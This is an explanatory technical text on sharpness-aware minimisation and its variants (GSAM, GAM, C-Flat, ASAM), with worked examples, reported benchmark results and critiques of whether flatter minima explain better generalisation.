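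In the earlier example, L = ½(10x² + y²) with ρ = 0.1, the gradients at (0.1, 1) are g = (1, 1) and g′ = (1.707, 1.071), so g⊥ = (−0.168, 0.268). With α = 0.3, GSAM updates with (1.757, 0.990). It moves slightly further than SAM along x, the sharp direction, and slightly less along y. The table shows the position after one step with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Method | Loss L | R0 | SAM objective L + R0 |
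|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.4490 | 0.1057 | 0.5547 |
| GSAM | 0.4524 | 0.1047 | 0.5571 |

GSAM ends with a lower R0 and a higher loss, as intended. The SAM objective is also slightly higher, because GSAM's extra move leaves that objective unchanged only when steps are very small.

Zhuang and colleagues trained 12 networks on ImageNet, and GSAM beat SAM on all of them, by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The table gives test accuracy for six of them. The Mixer is a network that combines image patches using plain fully connected layers. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

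| Network | SGD or AdamW | SAM | GSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-S/32 | 68.4% | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Training the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs did not significantly improve them, so SAM and GSAM still did better with equal computation. GSAM's advantage over SAM was less consistent when the researchers fine-tuned two of the transformers on four smaller datasets. ViT-B/16 averaged 93.5% accuracy after GSAM and 93.2% after SAM, while ViT-S/16 averaged 92.6% after either. Both transformers did worse on photographs of flowers after GSAM than after SAM.

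Some evidence also suggests that GSAM works for the stated reason. In ViT-B/32, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian fell and test accuracy increased as α rose. On the same network, the simple weighted sum reached 75.4%, compared with 73.6% for SAM and 76.8% for GSAM, so giving R0 extra weight produced more than half of GSAM's gain over SAM even without the right-angled step.

The theory is less convincing. Zhuang and colleagues say that GSAM provably generalises better than SAM, based on a PAC-Bayes bound that adds the training loss, R0 and a penalty term. But GSAM's extra step lowers R0 by raising the training loss by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. They reply that the two terms add up to the SAM objective only if the training radius equals a "true" radius determined by the data, but nobody knows that radius for a real dataset. Their guaranteed reduction in R0 also requires every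 eigenvalue of the Hessian to be bounded away from zero. Where the minimisers form a connected valley floor, some eigenvalues are zero, so the guaranteed reduction is zero too.

### Slopes in place of heights

Zhang, Xu and colleagues object to R0 itself. It records how high the loss gets within the radius, but not how steeply it climbs on the way. They proposed the first-order sharpness

R1(w) = ρ × { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L(w + ε)‖ }

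which is the radius times the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. They call it "first-order flatness".

R1 is never smaller than R0. Suppose the worst point in the ball is w + ε*. By the mean value theorem, the straight line from w to that point passes through some w + cε*, with c between 0 and 1, where

R0 = ∇L(w + cε*) · ε* ≤ ‖∇L(w + cε*)‖ × ‖ε*‖ ≤ R1

The first inequality holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because ε* is no longer than ρ and the slope at w + cε* is no steeper than the steepest slope in the ball. The loss can therefore rise by at most ρ times that steepest slope.

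A small R1 therefore guarantees a small R0, but not the reverse, which is why Zhang, Xu and colleagues call R1 the stronger measure. Being at least as large as R0 does not by itself make R1 more informative, since twice R0 is also at least as large and adds no information.

At many minima, R1 is exactly twice R0. If the loss is quadratic inside the ball, the gradient at distance ρ along the most curved direction has length λmax · ρ, and no other point in the ball has a longer one. So at the minimum

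R1 = λmax · ρ² and R0 = ½ · λmax · ρ²

Both measures then rank all minima in the same order as the top eigenvalue does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove the formula for R1 and present it as support for their measure, but it supports R0 equally well.

### Where the two measures disagree

R1 can add information only where the loss is not quadratic or the weights are not at a minimum. The table compares three losses at ρ = 0.1, each with a single weight t and a minimum at t = 0.

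| Loss | R0 | R1 | Curvature at 0 | Loss at t = 0.01 | Loss at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ · 10 · t² | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 0.025(1 − cos 100t) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 250 | 0.0115 | 0.015 |
| 500t⁴ | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.000005 | 0.8 |

R0 is the same for all three. The second loss is a row of ripples with three minima inside the ball, at 0 and about ±0.063. R0 measures the height of the ripples but not their spacing, whereas R1 rises to 0.25 because their sides are steep. This is the main case Zhang, Xu and colleagues had in mind.

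They also consider a ball that contains only one minimum, where the highest loss inside may be a poor guide to the loss outside. The third loss, for example, is almost level near zero and then rises sharply, and R1 measures the steep slope at the edge of the ball. At t = 0.2 the third loss is four times the first.

However, R1 does not measure curvature reliably in these cases. It is similar for the second and third losses, although their curvatures at the minimum are 250 and 0. For the ripples, the formula λmax = R1/ρ² gives 25, a tenth of the true value.

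Giving the ripples the worst score is also debatable. If the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways by 0.01, the rippled minimum has 23 times the test loss of the quadratic one. But the ripples never rise above 0.05, so for a shift of 0.2 the quadratic minimum is much worse. The better measure depends on how far the test loss shifts, which we cannot learn from the training data.

If small shifts are the concern, a smaller radius solves the problem without a new measure. With ρ = 0.01, R0 is 0.0115 for the ripples and 0.0005 for the quadratic loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would answer that users fix ρ in advance, and that no single value suits the whole of training.

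R1 has a clearer advantage away from a minimum. At (0, 1) on L = ½(10x² + y²), R0 is 0.105 and R1 is 0.142. Reducing the curvature along x from 10 to 1 lowers R1 to 0.11 but leaves R0 at 0.105. R1 can therefore detect a sharp direction at right angles to the current slope.

### How many minima lie within the radius?

Ripples matter only if real networks have them, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM and then moved the weights of each along 100 random directions. They measured the training loss at steps of 0.01 along each direction, up to a distance of 0.1, and found more than one dip in most directions.

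This supports the criticism only weakly. A dip along one line isn't necessarily a minimum in weight space, since the loss may continue to fall in other directions. The count also doesn't measure how deep the dips are. They may be extremely shallow, because a random move of length 0.1 hardly changes the loss of a network with millions of weights. R0 depends on the worst direction in the ball, and the experiment did not test that direction for ripples.

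### Training against steep slopes

The method GAM (Gradient norm Aware Minimization) minimises

L(w) + κ · R1(w)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. To a first approximation SAM already minimises L + ρ‖g‖, which penalises the slope at the current weights. GAM penalises the slope at the nearby point where it is steepest, and needs the gradient of the gradient's length to find that point. This gradient is

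∇‖g‖ = H · g / ‖g‖

GAM doesn't need the whole Hessian H for this, only its product with a list of numbers v. The product describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and

Hv ≈ [ ∇L(w + sv) − ∇L(w) ] / s

for a small number s. Standard software can also compute this Hessian-vector product exactly. A GAM step has five parts:

1. Compute g, the ordinary gradient at w.
2. Compute f = H · g/‖g‖, the direction in which the slope steepens fastest.
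3. Move the weights a distance ρ along f.
4. At that point, compute the gradient of the gradient's length with a second Hessian-vector product, and multiply it by ρ to get r.
5. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η(g + κ · r).

Like SAM, GAM replaces the exact maximum with one uphill step and drops the term for how that step changes with w. Replacing g in the last line with SAM's g′ combines GAM with SAM.

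At (0.1, 1) in the quadratic example, f is (7.07, 0.71), so the move is almost entirely along x, whereas SAM's perturbation has equal parts along x and y. GAM updates with (1.892, 1.045) when κ = 1, while SAM updates with (1.707, 1.071). The two updates point in similar directions, which fits the close relation between R1 and R0 on quadratic losses.

### What GAM gains and costs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100. These are the test accuracies with standard image alterations only.

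| Network | SGD | SGD with GAM | SAM | SAM with GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.32% | 79.53% | 79.27% | 80.45% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.47% | 82.21% | 82.03% | 83.13% |
| WideResNet | 81.40% | 83.45% | 83.41% | 84.31% |
| PyramidNet | 82.74% | 84.91% | 85.01% | 85.25% |

GAM without SAM did about as well as SAM. Adding GAM to SAM brought a further 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Part of GAM's gain comes from searching the neighbourhood around the current weights. GNP, an earlier method, penalises the slope only at the current weights, so it is equivalent to GAM with a radius of zero. GNP raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.32% to 78.80% and the ResNet-101's from 80.47% to 81.17%, less than half of GAM's gain on each. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took GNP's settings from its original paper but tuned GAM themselves, so the comparison may favour GAM somewhat.

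On ImageNet the differences were smaller. ViT-B/32 reached 73.10% accuracy with SAM, 73.58% with GAM and 73.70% with both. Across two ResNets and two transformers, the combination beat GAM alone by 0.12 to 0.27 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. GSAM beat SAM by 3.2 points on ViT-B/32, although in a different training set-up.

The largest gains came with wrong labels. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, a ResNet-32 reached 63.2% with SGD, 70.7% with SAM, 73.8% with GAM and 76.3% with both. (These are the best accuracies at any point in the run, not the final ones.)

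GAM sometimes lowered accuracy. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment, which alters the training images at random, adding GAM to SGD reduced accuracy from 97.14% to 96.83%, and adding it to SAM reduced accuracy from 97.58% to 97.49%. Combining the two penalties can also be worse than using GAM alone. On CIFAR-100, also with RandAugment, the PyramidNet reached 86.47% with GAM alone and 85.64% with both GAM and SAM.

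Using GAM at every step slows training substantially. The ResNet-18 processed 2,609 CIFAR-100 images per second with SGD, 1,318 with SAM, 655 with GAM and 628 with SAM and GAM together. But using GAM at only one step in ten, with a larger κ, kept nearly all the benefit. Combined with SAM, this reached 80.44% accuracy at 1,172 images per second, a gain of 1.17 points over SAM alone for about 12% more training time.

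Zhang, Xu and colleagues also derived a bound on the population loss that contains R1. This does not show that R1 is the better target, because their proof would also work with R0 in place of R1, and the bound would be tighter since R0 is never larger. They acknowledge that no theory explains whether a stronger measure of flatness is better for generalisation, or why combining R0 and R1 should help.

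### C-Flat and the fear of forgetting

In continual learning, a network usually learns each new task with little or no access to data from earlier tasks, and it may forget the earlier tasks. Flat minima should limit this forgetting, as they seemed to in the language models of Watts and colleagues.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, argue that SAM is not enough for this purpose because zeroth-order sharpness alone can favour sharper minima, "leading to a rather sensitive minima rather than a global optima". They cite Zhuang and colleagues as having proved that this measure can favour sharper minima.

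The citation does not support the claim about R0, because Zhuang and colleagues' lemma is about the sum L + R0. *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024) correctly states the point as one about the SAM objective. The rippled loss above, where the radius takes in several minima, is a better argument against R0 alone.

C-Flat's objective adds both measures to the loss:

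L(w) + R0(w) + κ · R1(w)

C-Flat takes the combination of SAM and GAM that Zhang, Xu and colleagues had already tested and applies it to continual learning. Its objective is still a sum, so the problem that GSAM was meant to solve remains. For example, with ρ = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, the objective is 0.07 at a minimum with zero loss and a top eigenvalue of 10, and 0.072 at a minimum with a loss of 0.065 and a top eigenvalue of 1, so it is lower at the sharper minimum.

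At a minimum where the loss is quadratic, C-Flat's whole objective reduces to L + (1 + 2κ)R0. With κ = 0.2 this is L + 1.4R0, which equals SAM's objective with a radius 18% larger. C-Flat therefore ranks such minima in the same order as SAM with that larger radius.

### What could "global" mean?

Bian and colleagues say that C-Flat moves smoothly to the "global optimal" of old and new tasks together. The phrase could mean the lowest loss over all tasks, the flattest of all global minimisers, or flatness that extends beyond the radius ρ, and their evidence is different for each.

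Their convergence proof establishes none of them. It treats each task separately and shows that the average squared gradient norm shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that the learning rate and ρ both shrink on a set schedule. A small gradient means only that the weights are near a point where the loss is level, which may be a poor local minimum or a saddle. The proof doesn't compare the final loss with the lowest possible one. In the paper's checklist, they state that it contains no new theoretical result.

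The experiments show that C-Flat improves accuracy, but not that it reaches the lowest loss over all tasks. One test used iCaRL, which keeps a few examples of old classes, and presented the CIFAR-100 classes five at a time. C-Flat raised accuracy on old tasks from 36.4% to 37.1% and on new ones from 80.3% to 82.2%. A network at the best joint solution would be unlikely to do so much worse on old tasks than on new ones. The main results do not include the natural comparison, a network trained on all the data at once.

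C-Flat finds flatter minima than SGD, but not the flattest. Curvature was measured at epoch 150 in a network trained with MEMO, which adds new layers for each task. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian was 21.1 with SGD and 6.3 with C-Flat, and the trace was 321 with SGD and 97 with C-Flat. A later variant of C-Flat reached a top eigenvalue of 2.6 in the same test.

The evidence about flatness beyond the radius is only visual. Bian and colleagues plotted the loss along the two most curved directions for three methods, and the surfaces look flatter with C-Flat. The objective depends only on the loss inside the ball. R1 can give some indication of the loss further out through the slope at the edge, as with 500t⁴, but no guarantee.

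C-Flat could reduce forgetting without reaching any of these optima, since lower curvature is enough to limit the rise in the old loss.

### Results in continual learning

Bian and colleagues added C-Flat to seven continual-learning methods in six settings, which differed in dataset and in how many classes arrived at a time. Average accuracy across the seven methods rose by 0.62 to 1.34 points, depending on the setting. Among the 42 combinations of method and setting, accuracy rose in 39, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The largest fall was 1.03 points, for iCaRL on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. All runs used the same random order of classes, and the paper gives no error bars.

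Those figures compare C-Flat with SGD, so they include whatever SAM alone would have gained. The paper also compares C-Flat with SAM directly. With Replay, which mixes stored examples of old classes into later training, C-Flat beat SGD by 2.39 points and SAM by 1.91, so SAM gained only 0.48 over SGD. A reduced version of C-Flat that ran faster than SAM still beat SAM by 1.04 points. Two existing methods had a built-in term for zeroth-order sharpness, and replacing that term with C-Flat raised accuracy from 73.12% to 73.57% in one and from 73.14% to 73.72% in the other.

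R1 seems to add something in this field, though the direct evidence covers few cases. It is also unclear how much of the benefit SAM would have gained from a larger radius.

A full C-Flat step takes four backward passes, compared with one for SGD and two for SAM. Bian and colleagues suggest applying C-Flat to only some steps and say that 10% is enough for an improvement. In their table, the gain averaged across the seven methods was about 0.74 points with C-Flat on every step, 0.55 on half of the steps and 0.25 on a tenth. With C-Flat on a tenth of the steps, one method did slightly worse than with SGD. In ordinary image classification, GAM kept far more of its benefit when applied to a tenth of the steps.

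### Cheaper versions

A year later, several of the same researchers repeated the tests with three to five random seeds and two more datasets (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *C-Flat++*). C-Flat's average gain over SGD was now 0.72 to 1.88 points, and it improved 52 of 56 cases. The worst result was a fall from 31.8% to 29.3% for the FOSTER method on photographs of birds. The repeated runs make the overall gain more credible than the original table did.

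C-Flat++ reduces the extra computation by using C-Flat only when the batch gradient is longer than expected. At each step, it compares the gradient's squared length with a threshold that follows an S-shaped curve over training. This is a crude test of sharpness, because the gradient's length measures slope, not curvature. It still worked fairly well, with an average gain of 0.70 to 1.37 points while running C-Flat on 24% to 31% of the steps. In one speed test, C-Flat++ processed 1,766 images per second, compared with 939 for C-Flat and 2,717 for SGD.

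The timing of those steps mattered too. Using C-Flat for only the first quarter of training gave an average accuracy of 69.43%, barely above SGD's 69.13%. Using it for only the last quarter gave 69.91%, and using it throughout gave 70.79%. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar but much stronger benefit from using SAM late in training.

C-Flat++ also complicates the claim about forgetting. In four of seven scenarios, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on old tasks fell more with their method than without it. They explain that the network starts from a higher accuracy and so can fall further. That is reasonable, and accuracy on old tasks after the final one usually was higher with the method. But with WA, a method that rebalances the output layer between old and new classes, the benefit of C-Flat came from learning the new task better and not from remembering the old ones. Accuracy on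 the newest task rose from 56.6% to 69.4%, while accuracy on the old tasks was almost unchanged, at 51.3% compared with 51.5%.

*A Faster Path to Continual Learning* introduces the latest version, C-Flat Turbo, which reuses old gradients as LookSAM does. It splits the gradient of R1 into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient at the nearby steep point. The perpendicular part changes slowly, even more slowly than the corresponding part of SAM's gradient, so the algorithm stores it and reuses it for several steps. The gradients become steadier as tasks accumulate, so the algorithm can recompute the stored part less often. C-Flat Turbo ran 1.0 to 1.25 times as fast as C-Flat, with similar or better accuracy.

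While developing the method, which was designed to go beyond R0, the researchers compared the sizes of its two corrections to the ordinary gradient during five epochs on a first task. SAM's correction was larger, and R1 added a relatively small adjustment to it. Most of the push towards flatter regions therefore still came from R0, the zeroth-order sharpness, as the network approached a minimum. A small correction can still have a lasting effect over thousands of steps, as GAM's extra point on CIFAR-100 suggests.

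## Are flatter minima the reason for the better test results?

SAM usually lowers the curvature of the training loss and usually improves test accuracy, but the lower curvature may not cause the improvement. Some sharp networks generalise well, some flat ones generalise badly, and at least one theory of SAM's advantage does not rely on flatness.

### The same function at different sharpness

The loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² depends only on the product of its two weights, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and both have zero loss. But the top eigenvalue, which is w₁² + w₂² by the formula used for adapters, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.1, R0 is 0.011 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

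Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the sharpness of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can change while its function stays the same. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The curvature along the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α², and the curvature along the next layer's rises by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some choice of α makes the Hessian's top eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

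Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, based on the size of the region where the error stays roughly constant, has the opposite problem. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that region has infinite volume at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so the definition makes all these minima equally flat. In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip gets thinner along the axes, but its area is infinite.

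These results refute the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. They do not show that a flat minimum can generalise badly, because the flat and sharp versions of a network make identical predictions. They also do not show that training ever reaches such lopsided weights. In practice, two networks with weights of different sizes, perhaps because of different weight decay, may differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to their predictions.

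### Scaling each perturbation with its weight

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, removed the effect of rescaling by limiting the relative change in each weight instead of the absolute change. They define adaptive sharpness as

{ max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) } − L(w)

where T is a diagonal matrix containing the sizes |wᵢ| of the weights. T⁻¹ε is then the list of relative changes εᵢ/|wᵢ|. If rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, it also multiplies the permitted change by 10. Every perturbation of the original network then has a counterpart in the rescaled one with the same relative size and the same loss, so the two maximums are equal. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness is 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

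Adaptive SAM, or ASAM, uses the perturbation

ε̂ = ρ · T²g / ‖Tg‖

and otherwise works like SAM. At (11, 0.1), where the product is 1.1, ordinary SAM with ρ = 0.1 leaves the first weight almost unchanged and doubles the second. This raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.72. Adaptive SAM enlarges both weights by 7.1%, exactly as it would at (1.1, 1), and the loss rises to 0.034.

In practice the method adds a small constant, typically 0.01, to each |wᵢ| so that weights near zero can still move. This makes the invariance only approximate, as Ueno and colleagues point out.

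Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and tested how strongly each kind of sharpness correlated with the gap between training and test performance. The table gives rank correlations, first for all the networks together and then with one setting varied at a time.

| What varied | Plain sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
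| All four settings | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 |

The largest improvement was for networks that differed in weight decay, which plain sharpness tended to rank in reverse. This fits the argument about scale, since weight decay directly changes the size of the weights. Neither measure was much use for networks that differed in dropout.

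The better measure produced only a slightly better training method. On CIFAR-100, adaptive SAM beat SAM on all eight networks, by 0.26 to 0.82 percentage points on seven. On the eighth, a VGG network, the gain was 2.28 points, but some of its runs failed altogether. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gained 0.24 points. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, adaptive SAM reached 67.7% accuracy, below both SAM (69.9%) and SGD (68.4%).

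Scaling also removes SAM's pull towards balanced weights. On a toy loss that is lowest when w₁w₂ = 0.04, SAM moved towards the balanced point (0.2, 0.2), while adaptive SAM settled near its starting point. If balance is part of why SAM helps low-rank adapters, adaptive SAM may lose that benefit.

### Symmetries of transformers

Other changes to the weights can leave a network's function unchanged. A transformer compares tokens using the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices, which produce its "queries" and "keys". For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA and K with K(A⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same product. If A is diagonal, this is rescaling, and adaptive sharpness cancels it. But A can also mix the columns of each matrix, which adaptive sharpness doesn't generally cancel.

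Suppose Q and K are both the single row (1, 1) and the loss is ½(QKᵀ − 2)². Rotating both rows by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0) and leaves QKᵀ unchanged, so the function is the same. But with ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness rises from 0.021 to 0.043. Plain R0 is 0.021 at both points because a rotation cannot change it.

*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) refers to work arguing that transformers need a measure defined on a quotient space, where all weight settings related by a symmetry count as one point. In the two-weight example, this space has one coordinate, the product p = w₁w₂. The loss ½(p − 1)² has curvature 1 at its minimum, no matter how the product is split between the weights. Geodesic sharpness, a measure from 2025, applies this idea to transformers. It accounts for the symmetries, then replaces straight-line moves with moves along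 geodesics, the curved-space equivalent of straight lines.

The result still depends on how distance is measured in the quotient space. If the target product were 3, the curvature at the minimum would be 1 measured in p but 9 measured in log p. Removing the symmetries gives identical functions the same score, but does not establish whether a lower score means better generalisation.

### Flatter networks that do worse

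Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a counterexample among ordinary trained networks, without rescaling them. In their comparison of batch sizes, described earlier, SAM with batches of 1,024 reached flatter minima than SGD with batches of 128, as measured by m-sharpness with m = 128, but gave higher test errors. All the networks were trained with the same weight decay and fitted every training example.

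Measuring m-sharpness at other radii did not rank all the networks in order of test error either. Among networks trained with the same batch size, the ranking was correct, and those trained with SAM were both flatter and more accurate than those trained with SGD. If the large-batch networks did worse partly because they had fewer weight updates, then the number of updates affected generalisation in a way that m-sharpness did not reflect.

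They also give a simple model, a linear classifier, in which sharpness cannot help. The worst perturbation for a single example x lowers its score by ρ‖x‖, whatever the weights are. Two sets of weights that produce the same scores on the training examples therefore have the same 1-sharpness, even if their predictions on new inputs differ.

These are isolated cases, but a broader survey by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) also found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy across modern networks and training settings. Wen, Li and Ma, who cite the survey in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), attribute this mainly to sharp networks that generalise well.

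### Can SAM end at a sharper point?

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that SAM often ended at sharper points than ordinary training and still performed better. They trained each network from ten random starts, using the same starting weights and data order for every method. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which are designed to be unaffected by rescaling the weights. Of these two, the Fisher–Rao norm multiplies the gradient by the weights, and Relative Flatness combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of its weights. Larger values of both mean a sharper point, despite the name Relative Flatness. The third measure is the average change in loss over 100 small random shifts of the weights.

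These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Augmentation" means randomly rotating and cropping the training images.

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness | Change under random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 | 0.000014 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 | 0.000058 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 | 0.19 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 | 0.13 |

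The least accurate network was the flattest by all three measures, and the most accurate was the sharpest by two. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 but mixed on TinyImageNet, where SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

None of these measures is R0 or the top eigenvalue, so the results do not contradict the experiments in which SAM lowered λmax. The measures may partly reflect how confident a network is. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the wrong class. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, this curvature falls about a hundredfold even if the scores are equally sensitive to the weights, so an overconfident network can look flat. SAM limits the size of a network's outputs, and augmentation makes the training images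 harder to fit, so both could raise measured sharpness by keeping p higher. Rescaling the output scores caused a related problem in language-model pretraining.

The results also depended on the perturbation radius, ρ. In a series of CIFAR-10 runs, a ρ of 0.0025 gave a network slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than ordinary training did. Accuracy peaked at 83.5% with ρ = 0.25, where the Fisher–Rao norm was 8.7. At ρ = 0.5 the norm rose to 14.8, but accuracy fell to 62.9%. No single level of sharpness was best across all the experiments.

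Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the rings narrowed. Training on random labels made the networks much sharper and reduced their test accuracy. Sharpness can therefore be a sign of memorisation or of a task that requires a tight boundary. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish what causes the link in image classifiers.

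### Four small networks and one rule

Wen and colleagues asked whether the flattest minimisers always generalise, which is a narrower question than whether sharpness and test error are correlated. They chose a task simple enough to answer this by proof. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. Their main experiments used d = 30 and 100 training examples, out of more than a billion possible inputs.

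They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM using a batch size of one, which their earlier theorem links to a lower trace. All four networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs. A bias is an adjustable constant added to a unit's weighted sum. The two normalisation layers are simplified versions of the usual ones.

| Network | Does every flattest minimiser generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
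|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The explanation begins with a formula for the trace. When a network fits every training example exactly under squared loss,

trace = (2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) describes how the network's output on example i responds to each weight. The formula involves only the training examples, so it places no direct limit on what the network does elsewhere.

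In the network with biases, this makes pure memorisation possible. A hidden unit whose weights copy one training input has a weighted sum of 30 on that input and at most 28 on any other. With a bias of −29, it is active only on that input. One such unit for each training example can produce all 100 correct labels, while the network outputs zero for every other input.

This memorising network is as flat as any network that fits the data. Suppose one unit is active on an input, with output a and outgoing weight v. Then

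‖∇f‖² = 31v² + a²

The 31 comes from the 30 inputs and the bias. To fit a label of +1 or −1, the product of a and v must have size 1, so the sum is at least 2√31, or about 11.1. Wen and colleagues prove the same lower limit when several units are active. The lowest possible trace is therefore about 22.3, and the memorising network reaches it once a and v have the right sizes.

A network that has learned the rule also reaches the minimum trace of 22.3. It needs only four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. For example, a unit with weights of 1 on those inputs and a bias of −1 is active only if both are +1. Exactly one unit is again active on each input, so the minimum is the same. The trace therefore can't be used to tell a network that labels every input correctly from one that has only memorised its 100 training examples.

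Wen and colleagues did not analyse the top eigenvalue, but the same formula implies that choosing the network with the lower top eigenvalue would pick the wrong one. In the memorising network, each example depends on its own unit, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, with about 0.22 in each. In the other network, about 25 examples share each unit and their gradients overlap, so the top eigenvalue is about 3. For small ρ, the memorising network would therefore be much flatter as measured by R0.

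Removing the biases rules out this kind of memorisation. A unit without a bias is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so it can't respond to only one example. Wen and colleagues proved that a minimal trace then keeps the overall size of the weights small, which limits the functions the network can represent. With somewhat more than d training examples, every flattest minimiser has an expected error of at most roughly d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the network with batch normalisation, they proved that minimisers that are nearly the flattest learn the rule, although the proof requires a specially structured training set.

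The experiments agreed with the theory in the first three cases. Without biases, SAM learned the rule perfectly. With biases, it reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to fall after 4,000 epochs. With batch normalisation, it learned the rule even without the special training set. The weights on the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.7 for any other input.

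The result was surprising for networks with layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden layer's outputs by their overall length. The flattest networks include both ones that memorise the training data and ones that generalise, yet SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. A low trace can't explain this, so something else about SAM or the network must be responsible, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

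How far this applies to larger networks is uncertain. The memorising construction works at any depth, but each hidden layer needs as many units as there are training examples, which would be 50,000 for CIFAR-10. It also requires that no training input lie inside the shape spanned by the others. The proof shows only that such networks exist. The evidence that SAM can end at a flat solution that generalises badly comes from experiments on one artificial rule.

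### Flat because the data say nothing

Schliserman and colleagues proved that flatness can mislead even for smooth convex losses, where ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise well. Their construction begins with an older example. Each data point z is a list of 2ⁿ random bits, where n is the number of training examples, and the loss is

½ Σ z(i) · w(i)²

A weight w(i) affects the loss only on examples where bit i is 1. Any particular bit is zero in all n training examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ bits, there is about a 63% chance that at least one bit is zero throughout. Setting the weight for that bit to 1 doesn't change the training loss. On new examples the bit is 1 half of the time, which gives a population loss of 0.25.

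To make this bad minimiser perfectly flat, they add one more weight, u, which affects every example, and use the loss

½ · max( 0, √( Σ z(i) · w(i)² + u² ) − b )²

The constant b creates a region of radius b where the loss is exactly zero. The bad minimiser, with the unused weight at 1 and all others at zero, lies at the centre of such a region in the training loss. With b = 0.1, its population loss is still about 0.20.

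Setting u = b and every other weight to zero gives zero loss on every possible example, so the population loss is also zero. But this point is at the edge of the flat region, and moving outwards by δ raises the loss by ½δ², which makes it as sharp as the smoothness condition permits. The ideal minimiser is therefore sharp. The training loss is flat around the bad minimiser because no training example tests the weight that is wrong.

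The same problem also has flat minimisers that generalise well, such as the point where all the weights are zero. But an algorithm that looks for flatness may not choose them. Schliserman and colleagues studied gradient descent on the exact SAM objective, with the true worst perturbation at every step. They repeated the construction in T separate blocks of weights, one for each training step. At each step, the worst perturbation points into a new block and pushes the weights a distance of about η(ρ − b) towards a bad minimiser. After T steps at right angles to one another, the population loss is proportional to

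η²(ρ − b)²T

With η = 0.1 and ρ − b = 0.05, this expression reaches 1 after 40,000 steps. The algorithm can still converge to a flat minimum of the training loss.

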